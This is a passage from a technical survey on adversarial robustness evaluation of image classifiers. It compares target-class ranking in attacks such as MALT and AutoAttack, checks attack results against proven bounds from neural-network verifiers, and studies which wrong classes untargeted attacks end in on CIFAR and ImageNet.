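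In the earlier example with three classes and a single input, class 1 is 1.2 behind the correct class and closes the gap at a rate of 1 as the input moves, while class 2 is 2.6 behind and closes it at a rate of 3. Dividing each gap by its rate gives distances of $1.2/1 = 1.2$ and $2.6/3 \approx 0.87$. The attacker can move the input by at most 1, so only class 2 is within reach. An attack that tries only one target would therefore fail if it ranked the classes by confidence, but succeed if it ranked them by distance.

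For a network, the gradients of the logits at the original image take the place of $w_t$ and $w_y$. MALT then runs as follows.

1. **Select candidates.** Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-100 this covers all 99.
2. **Score them.** Compute the gradient of each candidate's logit and divide the logit gap by the norm of the gradient difference.
3. **Sort.** Put the classes in order of distance, nearest first.
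4. **Attack.** Run targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on the nine nearest classes in turn, and stop at the first error.

Scoring 100 classes takes 100 backward passes, half as many passes as one targeted run of 100 steps. When the gradient differences have similar norms for all classes, this scoring gives the same order as ranking by confidence. The two rankings differ only if some classes gain on the true class much faster than others.

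Melamed and colleagues derive the score for $\ell_2$ changes, although all their tests use $\ell_\infty$ budgets. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the exact distance to class $t$ on a linear model is the logit gap divided by $\|w_t - w_y\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weight differences. The choice of norm can change the order of the classes. Suppose an input has four values and two wrong classes both have logits 1 below the correct class's. The gradient difference is (1, 1, 1, 1) for class A and (2.5, 0, 0, 0) for class B. Class B is closer under $\ell_2$ (0.4 against 0.5), but class A is closer under $\ell_\infty$ (0.25 against 0.4).

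| Class | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| B | 1/2.5 = 0.4 | 1/2.5 = 0.4 |

Class B is nearer if the attacker has to keep the perturbation's Euclidean length small, but class A is nearer if every value may change by up to the same amount. Using the $\ell_1$ norm would require no extra gradient computations, so an evaluator could match the score to the threat model with almost no extra work.

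### How much curvature the ranking can tolerate

MALT never updates its ranking, so the order at the original image has to hold, at least roughly, up to the nearest errors. Suppose that the gradient difference for each class changes by no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of its original length anywhere the attack might go. The gap then closes at between $1 - \alpha$ and $1 + \alpha$ times the original speed when the input moves in the original gradient direction, and no other direction can close it faster than $1 + \alpha$ times that speed. The true distance therefore lies between $d_t/(1+\alpha)$ and $d_t/(1-\alpha)$. A class $s$ with a smaller score than class $t$ is certain to be nearer if

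$$\frac{d_t}{d_s} > \frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With distances of 1.2 and 0.87, the order stays the same as long as the gradient differences change by less than about 16%. Classes with almost equal scores can swap places after a much smaller change. This does little harm with nine targets, because a vulnerable class only has to rank among the first nine.

Melamed and colleagues' linearity measurements, described earlier, give only indirect evidence about this condition. They cover one model per dataset, and they show how far a gradient moves, not whether the order of the classes changes. For example, the order would stay the same if all the gradient differences grew or shrank by the same factor.

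Counting successful attacks by the target's rank gives more direct evidence. On Swin-L, a large transformer for ImageNet, a much larger share of the successes came from the first target when classes were ranked by MALT than when they were ranked by confidence. On the ImageNet image mentioned earlier whose logits looked less linear than the others, AutoAttack failed, but MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit. On another image, the successful target ranked 18th by confidence.

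### Results on nine robust models

Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with the full AutoAttack on nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard, using budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | 5 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 36.88% to 42.67% | 56.52% to 59.90% |
| Reduction with MALT, in percentage points | 0 to 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
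| Additional images broken per model | 0 to 7 | 1 to 3 |
| Average speed-up | About 3.5 times | About 5 times |

Out of 65,000 combinations of model and image, MALT broke every one that AutoAttack broke and 22 more, 12 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet. Expanding the candidates from 100 classes to all 1,000 left robust accuracy on the Swin-L model unchanged at 59.84%. Classes below the top 100 by confidence therefore seem to matter little, at least on this model and when the attack targets only nine classes.

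The CIFAR-100 comparison somewhat favours MALT. Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each model and kept the best value, because the results varied from run to run, but took AutoAttack's figures from the RobustBench website. They tried to exclude lucky runs by counting only additional successes whose target was outside the nine most confident classes, but MALT still had five chances to find such a success. On ImageNet they ran both attacks themselves, because even the accuracy on unaltered images changed between software versions.

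MALT is faster than AutoAttack mainly because it leaves out FAB and Square Attack, and its ranking has little to do with the speed-up. If no search stops early, MALT takes 1,900 forward and backward passes per image. AutoAttack takes 9,727, of which FAB and Square Attack account for 7,727. Targeted Auto-PGD on the nine most confident classes takes 1,800 passes, so ranking classes by distance adds about 6%. An evaluator could save about as much time by running only this part of AutoAttack with its usual targets. The measured speed-up is smaller on CIFAR-100 because more images are misclassified early there, and AutoAttack then skips its slowest parts.

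MALT also omits Square Attack, and this omission is risky against defences that mask their gradients. Such a defence would distort both MALT's searches and the scores it uses to choose targets, whereas ranking classes by confidence doesn't use gradients.

### What so small a gain means

On these models, AutoAttack missed at most 0.07 percentage points of the errors that MALT found, although it targeted only nine of the 99 or 999 wrong classes. The gain from ranking by distance could be somewhat larger, because AutoAttack's other three parts may have found some errors that confidence ranking missed. Croce and Hein's results suggest that these parts add little, since the full AutoAttack measured at most 0.1 points lower robust accuracy than targeted Auto-PGD alone on two CIFAR-100 models and two ImageNet models. On models like these, the nine wrong classes the model is most confident in are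 therefore almost as good a choice as the nine nearest. Replacing AutoAttack with MALT does not change the order of the tested models on either dataset, but a gain of up to 0.07 points could reorder close competitors, and two of the ImageNet models are only 0.04 points apart under AutoAttack.

Errors of this size also appear without any change of targets. When Xie and colleagues ran PMA together with targeted Auto-PGD on the same nine models, they measured robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.06 points below AutoAttack's, almost the same range as MALT. The ImageNet figures come from separate runs with slightly different accuracies on unaltered images. MALT and the PMA combination may break different images, in which case using both would find more errors than either one. Checking this would require comparing the results image by image.

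AutoAttack tries every wrong class on CIFAR-10, so any errors it misses there result from a poor search, not a poor choice of targets. Xie and colleagues ran 17 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded. Robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack on nine of the models, and 0.99 points lower on the tenth, a classifier that mixes the outputs of different networks. On larger datasets, AutoAttack presumably still misses some errors in the classes it targets, in addition to any in the classes it never tries.

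The search also mattered more than the ranking in one of Melamed and colleagues' own tests. When they kept MALT's targets on the Swin-L model but replaced Auto-PGD with FAB, robust accuracy rose from 59.84% to 60.64%, meaning about 40 more images withstood the attack. MALT and AutoAttack differed by three images on that model.

These comparisons cannot reveal an error that all the attacks miss. MALT and the targeted part of AutoAttack use the same search, and each tries at most nine classes per image. If an image's only vulnerable class ranks low by both confidence and distance, both attacks may count the image as robust, which would make their close agreement misleading.

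Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object more broadly that AutoAttack's users cannot tell a strong defence from a weak attack. They propose a reference point called the attack frontier, which is the smallest successful change to each image found by a large pool of attacks that search for such changes. They also select smaller groups of attacks that come close to this frontier with a limited number of passes. On 13 defences not used to select the attacks, a group with 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 under the $\ell_2$ threat model. Under $\ell_\infty$, their groups did so on up to 10. A larger pool can only bring the frontier closer to the true smallest change, but the frontier still excludes errors that every attack in the pool misses.

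Searching all wrong classes on a sample of surviving images would test the choice of targets more directly. For 100 images from the Swin-L test, attacking each of the 999 wrong classes for 100 steps would take about 20 million passes. AutoAttack needs about 29 million for the roughly 3,000 images that survive it on this model, so the check is practical. If none of the 100 images failed, the evaluator could be 95% confident that such a search would find errors in fewer than 3% of the surviving images, which corresponds to less than 1.8 points of robust accuracy. Ruling out a difference as small as 0.1 points would require well over 1,000 images and several times as much computation as AutoAttack.

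## Attack results checked against proven bounds

Comparing two attacks shows which is stronger, but both may miss the same errors. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so an evaluator also needs a lower bound to limit how many errors could have been missed. A verifier provides one by proving, for as many images as it can, that no permitted change to the image alters the correct prediction. True robust accuracy lies between the share of images with such a proof and the share that survives an attack.

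### A proof for every wrong class

Verification also goes class by class. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, compute how small the margin between the true class and each wrong class could become anywhere in the permitted set. An image counts as proven only if $z_y$ stays above $z_t$ for every wrong class $t$. In terms of the logit difference $L_t = z_t - z_y$, the verifier computes a number $U_t$ that $L_t$ cannot exceed. If $\hat L_t$ is the highest value that an attack has reached for class $t$, then

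$$\hat L_t \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L_t(x') \;\le\; U_t.$$

A single positive $\hat L_t$ shows that the image is not robust, but proving that it is robust requires every $U_t$ to be negative. Suppose the best attack on the cat image brings truck's score to within 0.1 of cat's, so $\hat L_t = -0.1$, and the verifier's bound for truck is $U_t = 0.2$. Even if the verifier has ruled out every other class, the image remains undecided. It counts towards the upper bound on robust accuracy but not towards the lower one.

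An attack that skips some wrong classes to save time still gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but a verifier must rule out every wrong class, because an adversarial example for any class it skipped would invalidate the proof.

The simplest way to compute $U_t$ is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. These bounds are often too loose because IBP ignores how units vary together. Suppose two hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal $d$, which the attacker can move between 0 and 1, and $L_t = h_1 - h_2 - 0.1$. Then $L_t$ is always −0.1, so class $t$ can never win. IBP combines the highest $h_1$ with the lowest $h_2$ and gives $U_t = 0.9$. CROWN, which bounds each output by linear functions of the input, would give −0.1.

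A low proven robustness figure can result from a poor match between the model and the verifier. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and then used IBP to prove 89.32% of test images robust at a perturbation budget of 0.3. With CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds, they could prove only 34.74% robust for the same network.

### An MNIST model with a narrow gap

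Zhang, Chen and colleagues combined IBP and CROWN in a training method that makes networks easier to verify. Croce and Hein attacked one of the resulting MNIST models, for which they cite a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The model's true robust accuracy lies between this proven bound and AutoAttack's result, which limits how far each attack's estimate can be from the true value.

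| Attack | Measured robust accuracy | Too high by, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| FAB, targeted | 96.84% | 2.88 to 3.52 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% | 1.36 to 2.00 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 94.88% | 0.92 to 1.56 |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 94.77% | 0.81 to 1.45 |
| Square Attack | 93.97% | 0.01 to 0.65 |
| AutoAttack | 93.96% | 0 to 0.64 |

AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.64 points too high, or 64 of the 10,000 test images. The untargeted DLR attack missed at least 81 errors and the targeted one at least 92, although their results differ by only 11 images. An evaluator who took this close agreement as a sign of accuracy would have overstated robustness by at least 0.8 points.

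The targeted attack tried all nine wrong classes, so the choice of targets cannot explain its misses. Square Attack found nearly all of these errors without gradients, which suggests that this model's gradients are unreliable for finding them. The lower bound is slightly uncertain, because the best result that Zhang, Chen and colleagues report at this budget is a verified error of 7.02%, or 92.98% proven accuracy. With that figure, the gap to AutoAttack would be 0.98 points.

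### Exact checks on small networks

IBP and CROWN can leave an image undecided however long they run. A complete verifier eventually finds either a proof or an adversarial example for every image, so with enough time the two bounds meet. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built one for networks with ReLU units, which output their input $v$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If $v$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, these constraints describe the output $h$ exactly:

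$$h \ge v, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le u a, \qquad h \le v - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The constraints force $h = v$ when $a = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $a = 0$. The whole network becomes a set of linear constraints with one binary variable per unit, and a standard solver searches for a permitted image on which some wrong class has a higher logit than the true one.

Units whose input cannot change sign within the permitted set need no such variable. The verifier can also drop wrong classes early. For example, if the logit for cat never falls below 3 and the logit for truck never rises above 2.5, the network cannot predict truck, so the solver can ignore that class. Tjeng and colleagues eliminated an average of 6.57 classes per image this way on one MNIST network with a budget of 0.1.

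They obtained exact results on five MNIST networks. The table shows these as robust accuracy, converted from error rates. The last column counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and that have an adversarial example within the budget.

| MNIST network | Budget | Under PGD | Exact | Gap in points | Vulnerable images that PGD broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 | 88% |
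| Convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 | 82% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 | 79% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 | 57% |

The four convolutional networks have the same architecture, but each was trained for a different perturbation budget. The number of images PGD missed grew from 27 at the smallest budget to 976 at the largest.

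Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by the smallest change that caused an error, then measured how often PGD succeeded from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough, but its success rate fell sharply as the required change approached the largest one allowed. They suggest this is because an image with a close adversarial example probably has more starting points from which the search reaches an error. They point out that a developer could make a network look robust under PGD by training it so that its adversarial examples lie just inside that limit.

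These results concern ordinary PGD, and they leave open how many of the missed errors a class-by-class attack would have found.

### Searching for errors with a verifier

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, used much stronger attacks. They tested eight small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on all 10,000 test images with three attacks: MultiTargeted with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, a variant with the same settings but more varied starting points, and AutoAttack. They then ran the α,β-CROWN verifier on the images that no attack had broken. On six of the networks, 3,200 cases remained that were neither broken by an attack nor proven robust.

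BaB-Attack searches these cases for each pair of true class and target class, using the branch-and-bound method behind many verifiers. Once every ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and a solver can find the exact lowest margin in that region. With $N$ units there are up to $2^N$ combinations, too many to try, so the attack fixes a few units at a time and uses the verifier to discard groups of combinations that cannot contain an error.

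1. **Branch.** Fix eight more units, which splits each current region into 256 smaller ones.
2. **Bound.** Compute a lower bound on the margin in each region, and discard every region where the bound is positive.
3. **Select.** Sample some of the remaining regions, with a preference for those with the lowest bounds, and branch again.
4. **Solve.** Pass promising regions to a mixed-integer solver, which now has far fewer units to decide.

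In parallel, a second search starts from images that earlier attacks almost broke. It holds fixed the units on which these near misses agree and lets the solver change the others. This search mattered most on the larger MNIST network, where it raised the number of undecided images the attack broke from 10 to 32, out of 616.

The counts that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report give these figures for robust accuracy:

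| Network | Budget | After the three attacks | After BaB-Attack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 82.18% | 81.98% | 81.71% |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 73.62% | 73.30% | 67.46% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 48.99% | 48.96% | 47.48% |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 52.30% | 52.29% | 49.65% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 53.49% | 53.43% | 44.35% |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 21.07% | 20.81% | 9.00% |
| CIFAR-10 G | 2/255 | 50.15% | not needed | 50.15% |
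| CIFAR-10 H | 8/255 | 22.44% | not needed | 22.43% |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 undecided cases, compared with 56 for a mixed-integer solver working alone with the same one-hour limit. It was also faster, averaging 167 seconds per success on MNIST B, compared with 2,210 for the solver. FAB broke none of the undecided cases, even with 50 restarts, and a longer run of Square Attack broke seven, all on MNIST.

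The three original attacks had tried all nine wrong classes many times, so they missed the 88 errors because their searches within a class failed. These known misses amount to at most 0.32 points on any network. Some networks could have many more, because the verifier left 9.14 points undecided on E and 12.07 on F, and an hour of unsuccessful searching does not prove that an image is robust.

The results are clearer for networks G and H, which come from the tests by Tjeng and colleagues. In those tests, ordinary PGD left 51.77% of images unbroken on G and 23.48% on H. The later bounds show that PGD missed 162 errors on G and 104 or 105 on H. The three stronger attacks together missed none on G and at most one on H. They differed from PGD in their restarts, steps and losses as well as in their use of target classes, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of targeting alone. But it shows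 that attacks of this kind can find every error on a trained network with ten classes.

G and H may be unusually easy to attack. Their developers trained them for verification, which leaves few units that can switch on or off within the permitted set. Tjeng and colleagues could not rule out a switch for an average of 371 of G's 6,244 units and 1,906 of H's 107,496. Both networks are therefore probably close to linear within that set, and Gowal and colleagues proved that one search per class is enough under that condition.

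### How large a network a verifier can handle

The number of units that can switch affects verification time more than the total number of units. H was the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues checked, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images. Two of their MNIST networks had the same 4,804-unit architecture, but the adversarially trained one took 136 seconds per image on average, while the one trained for verification took 3.5 seconds. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that branch and bound struggles on large networks and on those not trained for verification because so many units can switch that fixing one simplifies the problem very little. Most robust models on public leaderboards are both large and adversarially trained.

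Verifiers have improved since then. The annual verifier competition had 25 benchmarks and eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks named after CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, the VGG-16 network and vision transformers. The standard VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, so the tools can at least process networks of ImageNet size. α,β-CROWN took first place and entered every benchmark.

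It is much easier for a verification tool to process a network than to prove a useful share of its test images robust at the usual perturbation budget. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses the images and the size of the permitted changes, and a tool scores nothing on a case it cannot decide. Each benchmark may take at most six hours, for example 100 cases at 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images would take 25 days on one machine, even if the tool could decide every case.

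Proofs and attacks can also disagree because of rounding. Ladner and colleagues note that earlier competitions accepted adversarial examples that exceeded the perturbation limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove an image robust while another found an adversarial example for it, and both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, the altered input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the misclassification appears only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the network's outputs, the tool still gets its points, but the example cannot invalidate another tool's proof.

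For ImageNet models, the evidence from proven bounds is therefore indirect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues described large vision models as beyond the verifiers of 2022, and the close checks above all involve ten classes and at most about 107,000 units. A proof for an ImageNet image must rule out all 999 wrong classes. On the small networks, strong attacks came very close to the true value in some cases, but in another, two attacks agreed within 11 images while each missed more than 80. MALT and AutoAttack could likewise agree closely on ImageNet and still miss many of the same errors.

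## Which classes untargeted attacks end in

When an untargeted attack succeeds on an ImageNet photograph of a sled dog, the classifier may simply answer with another breed of sled dog. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called such mistakes uninteresting and designed an attack to avoid them. Their iterative least-likely-class method targets the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the unaltered image:

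$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_{c} \ p_c(x).$$

Starting from the unaltered image, the attack repeats the step

$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{Proj}_{S(x)}\left(x^{(k)} - \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}}(x^{(k)}, y_{LL})\right)\right).$$

The minus sign makes the attack lower the cross-entropy loss for the target, which raises the target's probability. Each step moves every pixel value by one level out of 255, and a budget of 16 levels allows 20 steps. The least likely class usually looks nothing like the true one, so a successful run might make the model classify a dog as an airplane.

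Kurakin and colleagues tested an attack that targets the least likely class on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a standard Inception v3 network. The network misclassified most images even at fairly small perturbation budgets. They counted any wrong prediction as an error, so if the attack targeted "airplane" for an image of a dog, predicting another breed still counted. Attacks toward almost any class cause errors in a network without adversarial training. On a robust model, the least likely class may be one of the hardest targets, so this attack would probably overstate robust accuracy.

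They thought the problem was specific to datasets like ImageNet. They considered an ordinary untargeted attack sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because these datasets have few classes, all "highly distinct from each other". Later measurements on CIFAR-10 do not support this.

### Where the errors land on ImageNet

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, counted which wrong classes adversarial examples end in. From 19,025 validation images that seven standard networks all classified correctly, they made 289,244 adversarial examples, 173,549 with PGD and 115,695 with an attack by Carlini and Wagner. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong answer was one of the four wrong classes that the fooled model had ranked highest on the unaltered image. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes, that figure would be 0.4%.

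Ozbulak and colleagues also used WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy that ImageNet's labels come from, to check how often the wrong class was in the same broader group as the correct one. The even-draw column below follows from the size of each group.

| True class belongs to | Classes in group | Errors that stay in the group | With an even draw | Errors in the model's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
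| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 68.7% |
| Garments | 24 | 23.4% | 2.3% | 70.7% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

The canine and device groups are almost the same size, yet errors on canines stay within their group two and a half times as often as errors on devices. Errors on mechanisms rarely stay within their group, presumably because its objects share a function rather than an appearance. The last column varies much less. In every group in the study, between 60% and 80% of errors fall in the model's own top five, so the model's ranking predicts the wrong class more consistently than the dictionary does.

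These figures come from attacks transferred between networks, not from a robustness test. Each attack pushed an image towards a selected target class on one network, and the example was counted if it fooled another network. The figures therefore show which classes the second network predicts when an attack transfers, and an untargeted attack run directly on that network might end in different classes. The PGD budget was 38/255, more than nine times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. Images that fool many networks are also counted many times. Each source image contributes about 15 examples on average, but each canine image contributes about 21, so canines make up a larger share of the examples than of the source images.

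The paper's text counts 215,717 errors in the top five, which would be 74.6% of the total, but the table gives 71.1%. A count of 205,717 would match the table, so one digit is probably wrong.

Most mistakes on unattacked images also seem to stay within a broad group of similar classes. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) compares two versions of a network on 253 ImageNet classes that belong to ten such groups. The version trained to predict the exact class was right 71.18% of the time, while the version trained to predict only the group was right 96.52% of the time. This evidence is indirect because the two networks were trained separately. An attack may largely exaggerate confusions that the model already has.

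### Cats, dogs and other pairs

Adversarially trained models with only ten classes show the same concentration. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 19 CIFAR-10 models with untargeted Auto-PGD, using the DLR loss and a budget of 8/255. They averaged the models' confusion matrices, which show how often each true class is misclassified as each wrong one. A few entries accounted for most of the errors, and the averaged matrix was largely symmetric, so if many cats were misclassified as dogs, many dogs were also misclassified as cats.

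Some of the pairs are unsurprising, such as cat and dog or car and truck, but plane and ship, deer and frog, and deer and bird have little in common except the background. The models also tended to fail on the same images. After excluding two models with negligible robustness, all 17 of the others failed on 2,471 of the 10,000 test images, and none failed on 3,319. Birds, cats, deer and dogs were common among the images on which every model failed, while vehicles and horses were common among those on which none did.

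In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), Tian, Kuang and colleagues studied six datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found pairs of classes that models under attack mistook for each other at roughly equal rates. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, models often mistook 6s for 8s and 8s for 6s. On STL-10, whose classes resemble those of CIFAR-10, models classified almost no attacked dog images as trucks. Accuracy under attack also varied widely by class. A CIFAR-10 model trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 71.6% of car images under PGD, but only 25.3% of cat images.

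In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD on a baseline CIFAR-10 model. The model then classified almost half of the dog images as cats and over 40% of the cat images as dogs. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, at most 11% of dog images would be classified as cats. Hou and colleagues call such combinations "hard-class pairs". After they gave these pairs more weight in training, 30.6% of dog images were still classified as cats.

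### Why similar classes attract the attack

Part of the explanation is that both untargeted losses favour the leading wrong classes. The wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image set the direction of the first steps, and their weight in later steps grows as their probabilities rise. If those classes are the ones that resemble the true class, the untargeted attack effectively targets them.

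Hou and colleagues formalize this with the network's last layer. Let $h$ be the list of features that the network computes for the image just before that layer, and $w_j$ the weight vector for class $j$. Leaving aside the bias, the logit is

$$z_j = w_j \cdot h = \|w_j\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the two vectors. If all the weight vectors have the same length, the wrong class with the smallest angle has the highest logit and the largest weight in the cross-entropy gradient. Hou and colleagues define the hard classes of an image as the wrong classes at small angles. Standard training does not force the lengths to be equal, but they found them to be nearly so in practice.

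However, their lemma for the gradient omits a term. For a model that predicts every clean label perfectly, the lemma gives the gradient as a sum of the wrong-class vectors $w_j$ weighted by their probabilities $p_j$. The exact formula also contains $-(1 - p_y)w_y$, which pushes away from the true class. This term is zero only when $p_y = 1, $ but then every $p_j$ is also zero, and so is the whole gradient. The exact formula ranks the wrong classes in the same order, so the conclusion about hard classes still holds.

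This shows only that the early steps of the search move toward classes with high logits, not that visual or semantic resemblance causes attacks to concentrate in certain classes. Hou and colleagues propose resemblance as a hypothesis and support it with a two-dimensional plot of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, in which the network's features for cats and dogs lie close together. They define a hard class by angles inside the network, not by what people see. The plane and the ship in Schwinn and colleagues' matrix may be a hard pair because both appear against large areas of blue. Tian and colleagues also suspect that backgrounds matter, and report that changing an image's background can make the most vulnerable class more robust.

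Resemblance is also different from having a nearby decision boundary. When two classes share most of their features, a change that raises one logit tends to raise the other, so the attacker gains little on the difference. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1 and the image's features point exactly along the vector of its own class. For a wrong class whose vector is at an angle $\phi$ to that one,

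$$\text{logit gap} = \|h\|(1 - \cos\phi), \qquad \text{distance to the boundary} = \frac{\|h\|(1 - \cos\phi)}{\|w_t - w_y\|} = \|h\|\sin(\phi/2).$$

| Wrong class | Angle | Logit gap, in units of $\Vert h \Vert$ | Distance, in units of $\Vert h \Vert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 30° | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Dissimilar | 90° | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The dissimilar class is 7.5 times as far away as the similar one by logits, but only 2.7 times as far by the distance the features have to move. The attacker can move the features only by changing pixels. If the permitted pixel changes can move them three times as far towards the dissimilar class as towards the similar one, the dissimilar class has the nearer boundary, although both untargeted losses will at first push the attack towards the similar class. This is one way a reachable class can rank low by confidence, as the vulnerable classes in 18th and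 52nd place did in the tests of MALT.

*Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019) compares how much an image's predicted attributes, meaning describable properties of the object, must change before an attack causes an error. Changing a few attributes was enough for broad categories, but the attributes had to change considerably for the fine-grained classes of CUB, a dataset of bird species, even though the species share many attributes. Distance between attributes is not distance between pixels, so this does not prove that similar species are harder to confuse within an $\ell_\infty$ ball. It is still a reason not to assume that an image is close to the boundary with another class just because the two classes look alike.

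### Concentrating the attack or spreading it

If untargeted attacks keep ending in the same few classes, they can be improved in two opposite ways, and both have worked. Tian and colleagues concentrated the attack further by changing the softmax temperature, which amounts to multiplying the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy. This gave the leading wrong class a larger share of the gradient. A factor of 5 lowered robust accuracy from 56.3% to 54.6% on a TRADES model and from 58.2% to 54.3% on a model trained with another method, MART. The MART model's largest losses were among deer (10.2 points) and cats (9.1 points), two of the classes that were already most vulnerable.

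Schwinn and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks are less effective because they move toward a limited number of classes, and that targeting every class takes too much computation when there are many. Their four-part loss, Jitter, is meant to help an attack reach more classes in a single run.

1. **Rescale.** Divide the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiply by a constant (10 in their tests) and apply the softmax. Call the result $q$. A model's overall logit scale then no longer affects the attack.
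2. **Measure the distance.** Replace cross-entropy with $\|q - e_y\|_2$, where $e_y$ is the ideal answer, with 1 for the true class and 0 for all others.
3. **Add noise.** Add random Gaussian noise to $q$ at every step before computing the distance.
4. **Shrink the change.** After an error, divide the loss by the size of the perturbation, so that the attack looks for a smaller one. This has no effect on robust accuracy.

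The Euclidean distance in the second part avoids one weakness of cross-entropy. In the earlier example, cross-entropy was higher for a correct prediction that gave the true class 40% than for a wrong prediction that gave it 45%. The Euclidean distance is 0.63 for the correct prediction and 0.78 for the wrong one, so it ranks the wrong one as worse.

Suppose the rescaled softmax gives 60% to cat, the true class, 30% to dog and 10% to truck. Without noise, the gradient pushes dog's logit up 5.5 times as strongly as truck's. If the noise is −0.3 for dog and +0.3 for truck, the gradient pushes both logits up equally. The gradient still favors dog on average, but with noise some steps explore other directions.

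With 100 steps per image, Jitter gave lower robust accuracy than untargeted cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses on all 19 models. The median gain over the best of those three was about half a percentage point. The largest was 13.8 points, on a model by Jin and Rinard with logits close to zero. Rescaling alone lowered that model's accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%, adding the Euclidean distance changed it to 18.13%, and adding noise lowered it to 7.54%. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy on this model therefore came from repairing the gradient. Noise contributed a further 10.6 points, but it can change more than the choice of classes.

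There is direct evidence of greater variety for one other model. Schwinn and colleagues marked every pair of true and wrong class that occurred at least once, and Jitter produced clearly more such pairs than DLR. A pair that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred 500 times, so the comparison shows a wider range of wrong classes but not how evenly the errors are spread among them.

The Jitter paper did not compare Jitter with targeted attacks. On the TRADES model, Jitter lowered robust accuracy by 0.59 points relative to untargeted DLR. In Croce and Hein's tests on the same model, switching from untargeted to targeted DLR lowered it by 0.94 points, with 900 steps per image instead of Jitter's 100. The settings differed in other ways too, but a noisy untargeted search probably finds much, though not all, of what attacks on separate target classes find.

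Because both remedies help, concentration is hard to treat as a fault in itself. Whether it helps or harms depends on which classes the attack can reach.

### Whether a breed-for-breed error should count

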